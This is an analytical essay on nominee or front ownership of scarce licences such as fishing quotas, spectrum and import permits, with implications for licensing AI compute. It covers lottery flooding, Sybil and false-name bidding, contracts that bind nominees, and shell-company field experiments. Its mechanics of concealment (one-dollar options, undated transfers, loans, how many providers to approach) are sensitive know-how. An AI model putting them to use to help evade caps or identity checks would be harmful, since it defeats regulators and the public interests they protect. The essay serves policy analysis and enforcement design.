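# Nominee ownership of scarce public licences, and what it implies for licensing AI compute

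## What a nominee licence holder is and why public schemes attract them

A nominee licence holder is a person or company that holds a public licence in name while someone else controls it or takes its profit. The nominee is also called a front or straw man, and the undisclosed party behind it is the hidden owner. The arrangement can arise wherever a government rations a valuable permission and restricts who may hold it or how much one holder may have. Fishing quotas, radio frequencies, import permits, casino licences and export licences for advanced AI chips all fit that description, as would any future scheme that rationed the right to use large amounts of computing capacity.

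People use nominees because the rules restrict who may hold licences, or how many. Where anyone may hold any number, a person who wants more can buy them in their own name. A scarce licence earns its holder a licence rent, the profit that comes from other people's exclusion. Someone whom the rules bar from holding licences, or limit to a few, can still profit by using a nominee, as long as the rent covers the cost and risk of the arrangement.

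### How governments hand out scarce licences

*Scarcity and the State II* (Adriaanse, van Ommeren and colleagues, 2016), a comparative study of administrative law in seven European countries, distinguishes limited rights from scarce ones. A right is limited when an authority caps the number it will grant, and a limited right becomes scarce only when applicants outnumber the rights on offer. The cap may follow from nature, as with radio frequencies, or from policy, as with gambling licences and carbon permits. When rights are scarce, the authority has to allocate them among competing applicants, usually by first come first served, a lottery, an auction, a comparison of applicants by officials (a "beauty contest") or proportional division.

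The United States has used three of these methods for radio spectrum alone. For most of its history, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator, held comparative hearings to weigh each applicant's readiness and ability to serve the public, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum*. Congress authorised lotteries for some services in 1982. Gregson (1997), in *Auction Band Plays On as FCC Tries to Tune Licensing Sour Notes*, writes that the FCC began using lotteries for cellular licences in the 1980s because hearings took too long, and that "application mills", firms that produced lottery entries in bulk, made millions. A 1993 law led to auctions, and by February 2001 the FCC had held 32 and raised more than $32 billion.

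Fisheries mostly gave the rights free to the people already fishing instead. *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?*, a database from UHERO, the University of Hawaii's economic research group, covers the world's major catch share fisheries, where each holder owns a percentage of the annual catch limit. About 54 per cent of these fisheries allocated shares solely by past landings, 6 per cent used equal shares and 3 per cent used auctions. The rest combined methods, and 91 per cent of all the fisheries gave at least some weight to past landings. The formulas can be complicated. *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States divided its Mid-Atlantic surfclam fishery in 1990. Four fifths of a vessel's share depended on its average catch over ten years, with the two worst years left out and the four best counted twice, and the remaining fifth depended on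 the vessel's size.

An ownership cap or an eligibility rule can accompany any of these procedures. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001), a paper by two FCC staff members, notes that a limit on how much spectrum one licensee holds in a market can apply however the licensee acquired it. Fishing caps range from 2.7 per cent of the quota in one Pacific groundfish fishery to 40 per cent for ocean quahog, a clam. Eligibility rules also vary. The FCC's lotteries gave a preference to minority applicants, and its auction law directs it to give small businesses, women, minorities and rural telephone companies a chance to take part. The first quota in Alaska's halibut fishery went only to American citizens and entities that had landed fish between 1988 and 1990.

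The value of an extra name depends on how licences are allocated. In a lottery for a single licence, with one entry per person and 99 rivals, an honest entrant has a 1 per cent chance of winning. An entrant who also recruits nine nominees holds 10 of 109 entries, a chance of about 9 per cent. Under equal division, each added name brings nearly another full share, and under first come first served it brings another place in the queue. In hearings, officials examine each applicant, so one nominee with the right qualities helps a hidden owner more than many nominees would. In an auction, a nominee does not lower the market price but can let a bidder exceed a cap or claim a discount meant for others. Free grants to past users are the hardest to obtain through nominees, because the nominee needs a record of past use, such as a fishing history. Hidden owners therefore tend to use nominees later,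 when holders begin to sell.

A ban on resale can also encourage nominee ownership. Kwerel and Strack argue for open resale of spectrum licences because a ban would merely hide the winner's windfall and make the use of spectrum less efficient. Their argument implies that if the law forbids a transfer both sides want, the obvious substitute is a side agreement, meaning a private contract that passes on control or profit without transferring the licence.

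### A fisherman at the cap

Suppose a fishery caps each holder at 10 per cent of the quota, and a fisherman has reached the cap. His wife, brother and grown son then each buy 6 per cent with his money. He decides when the boats sail and who buys the fish, and he receives the proceeds. The official list has four holders, none over the cap, but one man controls 28 per cent of the quota.

The relatives are nominees and the fisherman is the hidden owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, uses nearly the same idea for companies. Its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (March 2023) describes a nominee as someone who acts on the instructions of a "nominator" with a more substantive claim to control or ownership. It also covers informal nominees like the fisherman's family, where a relative, friend or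 employee stands in for the real owner, often without a written contract.

A beneficial owner is always a human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, while a hidden owner can itself be a company. If the brother's 6 per cent is held by a company of which the brother is the only listed shareholder, the fisherman is that company's beneficial owner. If a fish processing firm had put up the money instead, the firm would be the hidden owner of the quota, and the beneficial owners would be the people who ultimately own or control the firm. FATF lets countries identify beneficial owners by a shareholding threshold of up to 25 per cent, but a person who exercises ultimate control counts even if he holds no shares.

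That kind of power is called de facto control, the actual ability to make the licence holder's decisions, with or without a majority stake. Courts and regulators test for it in different ways. In the example, it is easy to identify because the fisherman directs everything, but small changes to the facts can make it harder. A daughter who borrowed from a bank, skippers her own boat and sells her catch where she likes is not a nominee, even though she shares his surname. According to the trade news site FiskerForum, an Icelandic working group once proposed treating spouses and children as linked holders when applying the country's quota cap. This kind of attribution rule, which adds one party's holdings to another's, is simple to apply, but it would count the independent daughter's holdings towards her father's cap and miss a friend who acts as his nominee.

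When the nominee is a stranger, the hidden owner needs documents that leave the nominee with the title but no power to use it. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a study of shell companies for the World Bank and the United Nations, describes what a nominee company director usually signs: a waiver of any claim against the real owner, a power of attorney that hands control back to the owner, and an undated letter of resignation.

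None of this is unlawful in itself, and Nielson and Sharman think most nominee arrangements are innocent. Stockbrokers register shares in their own names so that trades settle faster. Development banks appoint nominee directors to monitor companies they have invested in. Some countries require a local resident on the board, and the two researchers had to supply one when they set up companies in Australia and New Zealand. A nominee becomes a problem for a licensing scheme when the rules depend on who the holder is and the arrangement hides this from the authority.

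### Exceeding a cap, borrowing eligibility, hiding a person

People use nominee licence holders for three purposes, and only one of them produces concentration by its nature.

The fisherman is an acceptable holder who wants more quota than the cap allows. Each nominee he adds gives him control of more of the fishery, and the public figures do not show this. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, adds up the squares of all holders' percentage shares. On the official list the family contributes 100 + 36 + 36 + 36, or 208 points. Counted as a single holder of 28 per cent, the fisherman contributes 784. The same gap can arise in real schemes. In the Gulf of Mexico reef fish programmes, one entity can control several quota accounts, and the managers check the cap at the lowest level of ownership they know of. An official review that Spiegel and colleagues cite concluded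 that businesses could therefore own or control more than the cap allows, but it did not show how many had done so.

A hidden owner who borrows eligibility, by contrast, belongs to a class that may not hold the licence and uses a nominee who may. Canada's inshore fishing rules are meant to prevent this. According to a June 2021 statement on openparliament.ca (2021), a site that publishes Canadian parliamentary proceedings, inshore licence holders may not pass the rights under their licence to a processing company, and lose their eligibility if they do. Suppose one processor secretly takes over one fisherman's licence. This defeats the rule, because a company gets a benefit the law meant for a fisherman, but the fishery still has as many separate controllers as before. Control starts to become concentrated when the same processor takes over a second licence.

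The remaining purpose is to hide a person whom the authority would refuse, for example because of a criminal record, sanctions or an earlier revocation. A single nominee is enough to cause harm, because the harm depends on who controls the licence. A casino with a hidden criminal owner is a serious problem even in a town with twenty independent casinos.

Some cases combine these motives. A foreign fleet owner who uses a dozen local citizens as fronts gets around a citizenship rule and probably a cap on licences as well. Measuring concentration requires knowing how many licences each hidden owner controls, and a report that a scheme is "full of fronts" does not give that number.

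### Hidden concentration and open purchase

Licences also become concentrated in a few hands without any concealment. When Iceland made its fishing quotas tradable across all species in 1991, the ten largest companies held 24 per cent. *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry* (2026), from the Icelandic food research institute Matís, reports that the ten largest now hold 57.7 per cent and the twenty largest hold 76.8 per cent. Most of this concentration came about through open mergers and purchases. It also appears to be legal, since the cap of 12 per cent per company would let nine companies own the entire quota.

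Companies have also accumulated fishing rights openly in the United States. Blue Harvest, a subsidiary of a private investment firm, bought 12 vessels and 27 permits in New England for $25 million in 2020. By 2022 it held 12 per cent of the permitted groundfish catch, below the programme's ceiling of 15.5 per cent. Leasing can also concentrate fishing without any change of ownership. A 2009 federal study of the surfclam and quahog fisheries found that quota holdings were at most mildly concentrated, but the use of quota was highly concentrated because large operators leased what others held. Someone who saw only that a few firms landed most of the fish could mistake any of this for fronting. The remedies differ, however, because open accumulation calls for a lower cap or a limit on leasing, and better investigation would not reduce it.

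Iceland also has a large grey area between the two. If one company owns less than half of another, the second company's quota does not count towards the first one's cap. Matís calls this a loophole and reports that many of the larger companies have used it to build cross-holdings that are not fully transparent. In the spring of 2025 the fisheries ministry published a draft bill to lower the threshold to 20 per cent, but the bill went no further after heavy criticism. A company that keeps its stake to 49 per cent is obeying the rule as written, and it is a nominee case only if some further, undisclosed agreement gives it control.

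Official statistics can make the distinction harder to see. The Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share* (2023) found no company or individual in Iceland above the 12 per cent cap, with the largest, Brim, at 11.34 per cent. But the count left out the combined holdings of related parties, which the agency was still working on. It therefore showed only whether any single named holder exceeded the cap, and the invented fisherman would have been well below it.

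### Why the known cases mislead

A nominee arrangement that works looks the same as several independent licence holders. It enters the record when something goes wrong, such as when a partner sues, a marriage ends or a tax inspector follows a payment. Nielson and Sharman mention the nominees who held money in Switzerland for Ferdinand Marcos, the former dictator of the Philippines. After his death, some of them apparently kept control of the assets against his family's wishes. Betrayals reach the literature far more easily than lasting loyalty does, so a reader of case histories will probably think nominees are less reliable than they are.

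The number of proven cases is also a poor guide to the number of real ones. Ten convictions are consistent with 20 offenders if the authorities catch half of them, and with 1,000 if they catch one in a hundred. We can't choose between those figures without an independent estimate of the detection rate, and comparisons between countries have the same problem. In FiskerForum's *Contrasting attitudes to quota ownership limits*, Sigurjón Thórðarson, a critic of Iceland's large quota holders, cites a Danish verdict that imposed fines in the millions of kroner and made the defendants give up fishing rights. He complains that comparable Icelandic cases go to a committee, and that the companies get time to bring themselves back under the limit. He is partisan, but if he is even roughly right, a count of court judgments would make fronting look more common in Denmark than in Iceland, whatever the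 true rates.

Incomplete detection distorts the mix of known cases as well as their total. Suppose 100 fronts rest on written contracts and 400 on trust between relatives. If investigators find a fifth of the first group and a fiftieth of the second, their files will contain 20 contract cases and 8 family ones. Contracts will then account for about 70 per cent of the known cases but only 20 per cent of all fronts. These numbers are invented, but the bias plausibly runs in this direction because, as Nielson and Sharman note, an arrangement between relatives or friends may leave no legal record.

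Some methods can find nominees without waiting for a case to surface. A researcher can pose as a customer and try to buy a nominee's services, or compare the winners of a lottery with what chance would produce. An auditor with legal powers can examine every holder in a scheme. These methods also make errors, and some count genuine holders as nominees. For example, an investigator who searches a licence register for shared surnames and addresses will flag the wife, brother and son who hold licences for a fisherman, but also the daughter who runs her own business independently.

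## When fronting pays: economic and game-theoretic models

The licence rent has to cover the cost of fronting, and that rent can be very large. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), Anne Krueger estimated rents in Turkey and India, which both rationed imports. For Turkey in 1968, she used prices for a sample of goods that made up about a tenth of all imports. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and they sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 per cent markup, she attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences, over two and a half times what the goods had cost on arrival. Across all imports, that came to about 15 per cent of national product. For India in 1964, she estimated more roughly that rents of all kinds were 7.3 per cent of national income, with import licences making up some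 70 per cent of the total.

Krueger mainly argued that people use up real resources competing for such rents, and that the allocation rule determines how. Where officials gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built plant they did not need. Where officials divided licences among wholesalers in proportion to their applications, too many small wholesalers went into business. Where officials chose recipients at their discretion, firms travelled to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. A nominee company serves the same purpose as a surplus wholesaler but costs less, because it collects another share without needing a warehouse. Krueger points out that this can happen even if only some people at the margin are willing to break the law.

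### The profit condition

A hidden owner gains from using a nominee when

V − w − c − pF > 0.

Here V is the licence rent over the life of the licence, minus any price paid for it, and w is the nominee's pay. The set-up cost c includes forming a company and filing the application. The last term is the expected penalty, where p is the chance of detection and F is what the hidden owner loses if caught, including fines and forfeiture.

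Suppose the rent is $1 million, the nominee wants $50,000 and the paperwork costs $20,000. If the authority catches one arrangement in twenty and discovery costs the owner $2 million, the expected penalty is $100,000 and the expected profit is $830,000. To remove that profit through enforcement alone, the authority would have to raise the chance of detection to about 47 per cent or the loss on detection to $18.6 million.

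Policy can act on every term. An authority can lower V by issuing more licences, or by auctioning them or charging an annual fee, which moves the rent to the public purse. Penalties on nominees raise w, since people want more pay for more risk. Requirements that only a working business can meet, such as having a boat and crew, raise c. Audits and ownership registers raise p. Forfeiture raises F, especially if it extends to licences the hidden owner holds lawfully. But if a company caught above a quota cap merely gets time to sell the excess, as Sigurjón Thórðarson complained of Iceland, F is close to zero and even certain detection will not deter it much.

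Inspection costs money, so an authority also has to decide whom to inspect. *Financial constraints and verification* (2021) models a government that gives poorer applicants a deeper discount and can pay to check their budgets. In the best scheme, the government inspects only applicants who report low budgets, choosing them at random but with a higher probability when they are more likely to receive the good. The same logic suggests auditing licence holders in proportion to the benefit they claim.

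The profit condition compares fronting with doing nothing, so it overstates the gain from fronting wherever a lawful substitute exists. A fishing company that can lease quota, or buy 49 per cent of another quota holder without breaching a cap, can already get much of what a nominee would provide. For that company, V is only the extra gain from secret control. Fronting should therefore be rarer in schemes that let holders lease freely.

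### Flooding a lottery

In a lottery the model also gives the number of nominees a hidden owner should use. Suppose an authority draws m licences among n honest applicants, who enter once each, and k nominee applications that all belong to one hidden owner. The owner can expect to win mk/(n + k) licences. Let c now stand for the whole cost of one nominee application, including the nominee's pay and the expected penalty. The expected profit is then Vmk/(n + k) − ck. Each further application helps less than the one before, because it partly competes with the owner's other applications. The owner does best to stop when the next application would bring in only what it costs, which happens when

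Vmn/(n + k)² = c.

With ten licences worth $1 million each, 100 honest applicants and a cost of $1,000 per nominee application, (n + k)² is 1 million. There are therefore 1,000 applications in all, and the hidden owner controls 900 of them. The owner spends $900,000 and expects to win nine of the ten licences. Higher costs change the result as follows.

| Cost per nominee application | Nominee applications | Expected licences, out of 10 | Expected profit |
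|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 900 | 9.0 | $8.1 million |
| $10,000 | 216 | 6.8 | $4.7 million |
| $50,000 | 41 | 2.9 | $0.9 million |
| $100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fronting stops being profitable once each entry costs $100,000, because that is what an entry is worth when 100 people compete for ten $1 million licences. But charging everyone that much would also take the honest applicants' whole expected gain, so the authority would in effect be selling the licences. A requirement that mainly burdens fronting avoids this. An interview about how the applicant plans to use the licence might take an honest entrant an hour, while a hidden owner would have to coach 900 people for it. Real entry fees have been far below $100,000. *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (Che, Gale and Kim, 2012) reports that the FCC's cellular lotteries drew nearly 400,000 applications, and that entry was free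 at first and cost $230 in 1993.

The example has a single hidden owner, but others could hide their ownership too. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) studies a contest of this form in which every player may enter under several names. In the paper's illustration, a prize of 10 goes to one of the names entered, each name costs 0.1, and other players have entered three. A player with one name expects 2.4 and a player with two expects 3.8. If names cost nothing, the contest has no equilibrium, because every player always wants to enter another name.

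Competition among hidden owners increases the number of applications but spreads the licences more widely. If two hidden owners compete for the ten licences at $1,000 per application, each enters about 2,500 names and expects 4.9 licences. With ten hidden owners, each enters about 890 and expects roughly one. Together the ten spend $8.9 million on applications for licences worth $10 million, roughly as one would expect from Krueger's argument, although any part of this paid to nominees is a transfer rather than waste. Nearly 99 per cent of the applications are then fronts, but no owner can expect more than a tenth of the licences, so heavy fronting produces concentrated control only if few people can organise it.

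The calculation also treats each nominee's risk of exposure as separate, which probably overstates how many names an owner would risk using. An investigator who catches one nominee may be able to trace the money to the others. If each of 900 nominees has a one in a thousand chance of being found out, there is about a 59 per cent chance that at least one will be. An owner who stands to lose everything at the first discovery will enter far fewer names, or pay intermediaries to keep groups of nominees apart.

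### Why identity checks are not enough

Computer scientists know this problem as the Sybil attack, in which one party joins a system under many identities. Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that the attack is always possible without a trusted central authority to vouch for members, except under unrealistic conditions such as near-equal resources and simultaneous checks on everyone. If a network requires each newcomer to solve a hard computational puzzle, a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest member can solve ten puzzles and obtain ten identities. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the participant can obtain any number of identities, because the same computer can take every test.

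A government, as a central authority, can stop invented applicants by asking for passports or tax numbers, but nominees pass such checks because they are real people. A passport shows that two applicants are different people, but not whether one takes orders from the other. In the profit condition, the check raises the price of a name from almost nothing to whatever a willing person charges. Douceur's point about testing newcomers one at a time also applies to licensing. If every applicant must show $1 million in the bank, a hidden owner can pass the same million from nominee to nominee, unless officials check all the balances on the same day.

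An authority might instead look for an allocation rule under which extra names are useless. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) consider rules for allocating a single good that treat applicants alike, always hand out the good, and charge nothing to anyone who places no value on it. They prove that only a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid, also gives people no reason to misstate what the good is worth to them or to add a name. Lotteries do not meet all of these conditions. The result matters for nominees as well as for fake accounts, because Pan and colleagues count a friend who takes part on someone's behalf as a Sybil.

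The theorem is less helpful to an authority with an ownership cap or an eligibility rule, because a bidder barred by either can win only through a nominee. It also does not cover sales of several units to bidders who each want one.

Relaxing the conditions makes other rules possible, but with drawbacks. If the authority need not always hand out the good, it can reduce the total it distributes as the number of names grows. In one example from Pan and colleagues, the total halves with every additional applicant, so that with ten applicants the authority would distribute less than a thousandth of what it has. They also show that some lotteries among high bidders pass a weaker test, which requires only that using extra names does not benefit an applicant on average when everyone else is honest.

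In *Reversing Reserve Logic*, Odahara (2026) models a milder form of withholding, motivated by concert tickets and time on AI accelerator chips. The operator cannot tell how many accounts one party controls and wants to serve intended users, some of whom have little cash. Each account posts a deposit, and only the account with the highest deposit can win. The best rule of the kind Odahara considers refunds deposits when the strongest rival is weak and keeps them when the rival is stronger. When the rival is very strong, the operator gives the slot to nobody, because a close race at high deposits suggests that the leader is a large outsider. In two numerical illustrations, the operator withholds the slot in 1.8 and 2.9 per cent of cases, and intended users gain 1.2 and 4.7 per cent compared with the best rule that always serves the leader. Odahara assumes that the outsider values the slot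 less than intended users do, so the model does not cover a hidden owner who would make the best use of the chips.

Checks for common control can also be selective. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) analyses schemes in which an organiser checks whether particular groups of bids come from different people and discards some bids if they do not. The organiser can then concentrate on combinations of names that one person would profit from holding. Nominees are harder to check than e-mail accounts because the organiser has to establish who gives them instructions.

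### Splitting a bid between two names

A nominee can lower the price in an auction that sells several licences together, even if there is no cap to evade, but not in an auction for one licence. The standard example is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price rule to several items. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total of accepted bids. Each winner then pays the extra value the other bidders would have received if it had not taken part.

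Suppose two licences are for sale and a rival bids 8 for the pair, with no interest in either one alone. A bidder who values the pair at 10 and bids under one name wins both and pays 8, the value the rival would have received without this bidder. If the same bidder instead uses two names, each bidding 9 for one licence, the names win with a combined 18. Without the first name, the best allocation would give the second name its licence, worth 9 by its bid, because that beats the rival's 8. The second name gets the same 9 when the first is present, so the first takes nothing from the others and pays nothing. The same calculation applies to the second name, so the bidder gets both licences free.

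Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) gave false-name bidding its name in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*. In their example, splitting a bid cuts the price from 12 to 10. They also proved that no auction for combinations of goods can both be immune to false names and always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. But the VCG auction is safe when the goods are identical and each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. The danger arises when items are worth more together than apart, as neighbouring spectrum licences often are.

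Bid splitting is also risky, because its payoff depends on what rivals want. If the rival in the example bids 15 for the pair, the two names still win, but each pays 6, so the bidder spends 12 on licences worth 10. If the rival wants only one licence and bids 4 for it, a single name would pay 4 for the pair, while two names would pay 4 each. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019) show in *VCG Under False-name Attacks* that with two bidders and two identical items, honest bidding is an equilibrium whenever the chance that a bidder wants just one item is at least two thirds. With three or more bidders, no single threshold works for every distribution of values. A hidden owner who knows little about the competition may therefore do better with one name, while an owner who knows that the main rival needs the whole package has a strong reason to use two.

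### The nominee who keeps the licence

Because the nominee owns the licence on paper, they can stop paying over the profits, sell the licence or threaten to report the arrangement, and the hidden owner cannot easily complain to the authority. Lenders face a related problem. Che and colleagues note that investors refuse to finance an asset when its returns cannot be verified, because the owner may be able to abscond with them.

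The risk that the nominee keeps the licence matters more when the hidden owner has paid for it. Suppose this happens with probability d, ignoring the risk of detection. If a licence worth $1 million came free in a lottery and the nominee and paperwork cost $70,000, the expected profit is $1 million × (1 − d) − $70,000, which is positive unless d exceeds 93 per cent. If the hidden owner also gave the nominee $800,000 to buy the licence, the arrangement becomes unprofitable once d passes 13 per cent. An owner can therefore profit from using an unreliable nominee when the licence is free, but needs a trusted nominee or binding documents when buying one.

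A loan is the least conspicuous of those documents. It looks much like an ordinary bank loan, so a court may well enforce it without asking what else the parties agreed. The hidden owner lends the nominee $800,000 at interest, secured on the business. A nominee who breaks the agreement and keeps the licence still owes the money, so the gain from disloyalty falls from $1 million to $200,000. If the interest absorbs most of the profit, the hidden owner also collects the rent through the loan payments.

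An option goes further by giving the hidden owner, or someone the owner chooses, the right to buy the licence or the company that holds it at a fixed low price. If the price is one dollar, the nominee gains nothing from a rise in the licence's value and will struggle to find another buyer. If the hidden owner is not allowed to hold the licence personally, the option can name a replacement nominee. An undated transfer is faster still, because the nominee signs the form in advance and the owner fills in the date when it is needed, just as nominee directors sign undated letters of resignation. Where transfers need official approval, though, the form works only if the authority accepts it.

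These documents reduce the risk of betrayal but make detection more likely. An option at one dollar is hard to explain to an auditor, and a court may refuse to enforce an agreement whose purpose was to evade the licensing law. A hidden owner can do without such documents by using trusted relatives. This can work for small holdings, but few people have 50 relatives who are both eligible and loyal, so an owner who wants a large share of a scheme will usually have to recruit strangers and either bind them with contracts or pay them enough that they prefer to stay.

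The authority can exploit the same weakness. Suppose it allowed any nominee who reported the arrangement to keep a licence worth $1 million. A nominee would then want roughly $1 million to stay silent, which would eliminate the hidden owner's profit, unless a loan or family loyalty made reporting unattractive. But a genuine licence holder could falsely accuse an honest lender to escape a debt, and some people might become nominees intending to report the hidden owner. A smaller reward, or immunity from prosecution alone, would raise w by less and encourage fewer false accusations.

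### The argument that fronting repairs a bad allocation

There is a serious economic case for tolerating some fronting. Suppose a lottery gives a licence to someone who can earn $100,000 with it, while an experienced firm could earn $300,000. If the law forbids transfer, a secret lease at $200,000 leaves both parties better off and puts the licence to better use. On this view, the nominee arrangement undoes part of the harm that the transfer ban causes.

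Che and colleagues make the argument more carefully. In their model, people differ in how much they value a good and in how much money they have. A competitive market gives the good to people who both value it highly and can afford it, so some who value it highly go without. A lottery at a low price reaches some of these people. If winners may resell, those who value the good highly keep it and the others sell to people who value it more. A lottery with resale produces more total value than the market, while a lottery without resale produces less. The finding supports letting licences change hands, through side agreements if the law allows no other way.

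In the same model, nominees could destroy the benefit. Che and colleagues assume that each person enters the lottery only once, and observe that repeated entry would have much the same effect as adding speculators, who have no use for the good and enter only to resell it. As the number of speculators grows without limit, even the best scheme with unrestricted resale ends up no better than an ordinary market. The speculators crowd poor applicants with good uses for the licence out of the draw. One remedy in the model is to delay resale. If the entry price is $60 and the licence is worth $100 over its whole life to a low-value user, banning resale for the first 40 per cent of that life makes speculation unprofitable. A nominee can defeat this remedy by signing over control on the first day and transferring the title when the ban ends.

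The efficiency defence also assumes that whoever will pay most for a licence will put it to the best use. *On Framework and Hybrid Auction Approach to the Spectrum Licensing Procedure* (Dikshit and Narahari, 2018) describes a region with two licences, one of which belongs to firm A. The public would gain if firm B won the other, because the two firms would compete. But A may bid more than B, since winning would give it a monopoly. If a cap stops A from bidding and A wins through a nominee, the licence goes to the highest bidder, but customers pay more than if B had won.

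Caps and eligibility rules may also have purposes that total output does not measure. A legislature may want to keep fishing income in coastal villages, or to prevent one company from gaining enough political influence to rewrite the rules. Economists can estimate how much output such choices sacrifice, but an owner's evasion of the rule does not show that the sacrifice was too large. And because fronting depends on secrecy, the extra licences go to the firms with the most loyal associates or the least fear of prosecution, while a more productive firm that obeys the law gets none.

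The defence is most convincing where a resale ban protects no competition and serves no group that the legislature meant to favour. Even then, open resale would deliver the same gains to every firm, and the authority would know who holds each licence. Where a cap exists to preserve rival suppliers, the defence mostly fails, because the hidden transfer is the harm the cap was meant to prevent.

### Predictions that data could test

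If nominees are inflating a lottery, applications should fall sharply when applying becomes more expensive or officials begin to check who is behind each application. Applications should also rise with the value of the licence, at a rate that depends on how many hidden owners are competing. In the lottery model with one hidden owner, total applications grow with the square root of the licence's value, so a licence worth four times as much attracts twice as many. With many competing hidden owners, applications grow almost in proportion to value. Honest people also respond to value and fees, so a new identity check is a better test for nominees than a price change.

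A hidden owner who pays for each nominee has a reason to put as many licences in that nominee's name as the ownership cap allows, so holdings should bunch just below the cap. Honest firms that have grown to the legal limit will bunch there too, so bunching is weak evidence of fronting unless the holders share a lender, an address or a customer. Lowering the cap would be a better test, because honest holders would sell their excess licences to unconnected buyers, while hidden owners would transfer theirs to new nominees and keep using the same boats or equipment.

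The number of companies formed to meet eligibility rules should rise in proportion to the advantage on offer. If a spectrum auction doubles its discount for small firms, more bidders without a trading history should appear, with money from firms that do not qualify. Where the law bans resale for a fixed period, transfers should cluster soon after the ban ends, and licences won by nominees should pass to a few buyers who had financed those nominees from the start.

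Because nominees may be disloyal, small groups of fronts should consist mostly of relatives and leave few documents, while large groups should rely on strangers bound by loans and options, especially where the hidden owner had to buy the licences. A large network of unrelated nominees who held expensive licences for years, with no contracts and only modest pay, would be strong evidence against this account of how hidden owners keep control.

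## How easily a front company can be bought: field experiments and ownership registers

Two terms in the profit condition, the set-up cost and the nominee's pay, have something like a market price. Firms all over the world sell shell companies, which are legal entities with no staff or business, and many will also supply a person to act as director. Most shell companies are lawful and often serve as holding companies. But a shell company that nobody can trace to its owner is a convenient way to apply for a licence that the owner is not allowed to hold. Researchers have posed as customers to find out how easy such companies are to buy.

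### Emails from 21 invented consultants

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman report sending 7,456 emails to 3,771 corporate service providers (firms that form and sell companies) in 181 countries. No official list of these firms exists, so the team found them mainly through internet searches. Nearly half of the firms were in the United States.

A working paper on the same experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, also titled *Global Shell Games*, describes the method. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company to cut their taxes, limit their liability and keep their affairs confidential. Most also asked what identity documents the firm required. The researchers varied the rest of the message at random. In the comparison version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand.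 Other firms heard from a consultant on government procurement in a highly corrupt country, or from a Lebanese, Pakistani, Palestinian or Yemeni citizen in Saudi Arabia who worked for Muslim charities. Further versions cited the international rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

The FATF's rules require that authorities be able to find out who really owns a company. The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the firm demanded a certified copy of a government photo identity document, as partly compliant if it accepted weaker proof, and as non-compliant if it asked for none. They recorded refusals and silence separately. Two people coded each reply, and a senior researcher settled disagreements.

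Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none. Outside a separate American sample, 8.4 per cent of all emails, including unanswered ones, led to an offer of a company with no identity check. A buyer would need to write to about 12 firms on average. The researchers stopped before buying anything, so a firm could have become stricter later. But in an earlier test, Sharman followed 45 providers to the final step, and none changed its requirements.

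*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) breaks down 2,161 of the emails by type of country. All of them came from consultants in the eight low-risk countries, though some mentioned the rules, penalties or proper business conduct. The figures are rounded percentages of emails sent.

| Outcome | OECD (rich) countries | Tax havens | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
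| No reply | 47 | 33 | 56 |
| Refused service | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Required certified photo identity | 13 | 37 | 10 |
| Accepted uncertified photo identity | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Required no photo identity | 13 | 5 | 8 |

Firms in tax havens were by far the most careful. Allred and colleagues suggest that small havens depend on the incorporation business and would suffer badly from an FATF blacklisting. Findley and colleagues also concluded that poor countries do better than rich ones, but this depends on the measure. Firms in developing countries were less likely than those in rich countries to waive photo identification, but also slightly less likely to insist on a certified copy. More than half of the firms in developing countries never answered.

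The American results were worse. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the separate United States sample asked for notarised documents. Among specialist incorporation services, as opposed to law firms, an untraceable company was easier to get in the United States than in any other country except Kenya.

Some firms that didn't reply may have been turning away a suspicious customer, which would mean the rules work better than these figures suggest. To check, the researchers wrote again to the silent firms under another name, asking only whether they were still in business. More than nine in ten ignored that message too, which suggests that most of the silence was not a refusal. But caution probably explains some of it, because 58 per cent of firms outside the American sample ignored the consultant with the terrorism profile, compared with 45 per cent who ignored the one with the harmless profile.

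The corruption profile made little difference. Demands for certified identity documents fell from 18.9 to 15.2 per cent of emails, which Findley and colleagues found particularly worrying. Most of that drop came from firms that did not reply, and among those that did, about a third demanded certified documents from either customer. Telling firms about the FATF's rules had no clear effect. In the United States, telling firms that the tax authority enforced the rules cut offers without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent, so a domestic enforcer that firms already fear may matter more than knowledge of the FATF's rules.

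For licensing, the harmless consultant is the most relevant customer, because a processing company that wants to control more fishing quota, or a telecoms firm that wants a small-business discount, will not look like a terrorist to the firm that sells it a company.

### Nominees offered to customers who had not asked

An untraceable company still needs someone to sign its papers. Nielson and Sharman studied how often providers offer such a person, using 20,079 emails from a later round of experiments. Some of the data came from a repeat of the original study, and some from the project behind *Banking bad?* (2024), in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed shell companies and used them to ask banks for accounts. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) date the repeat to 2020–21.

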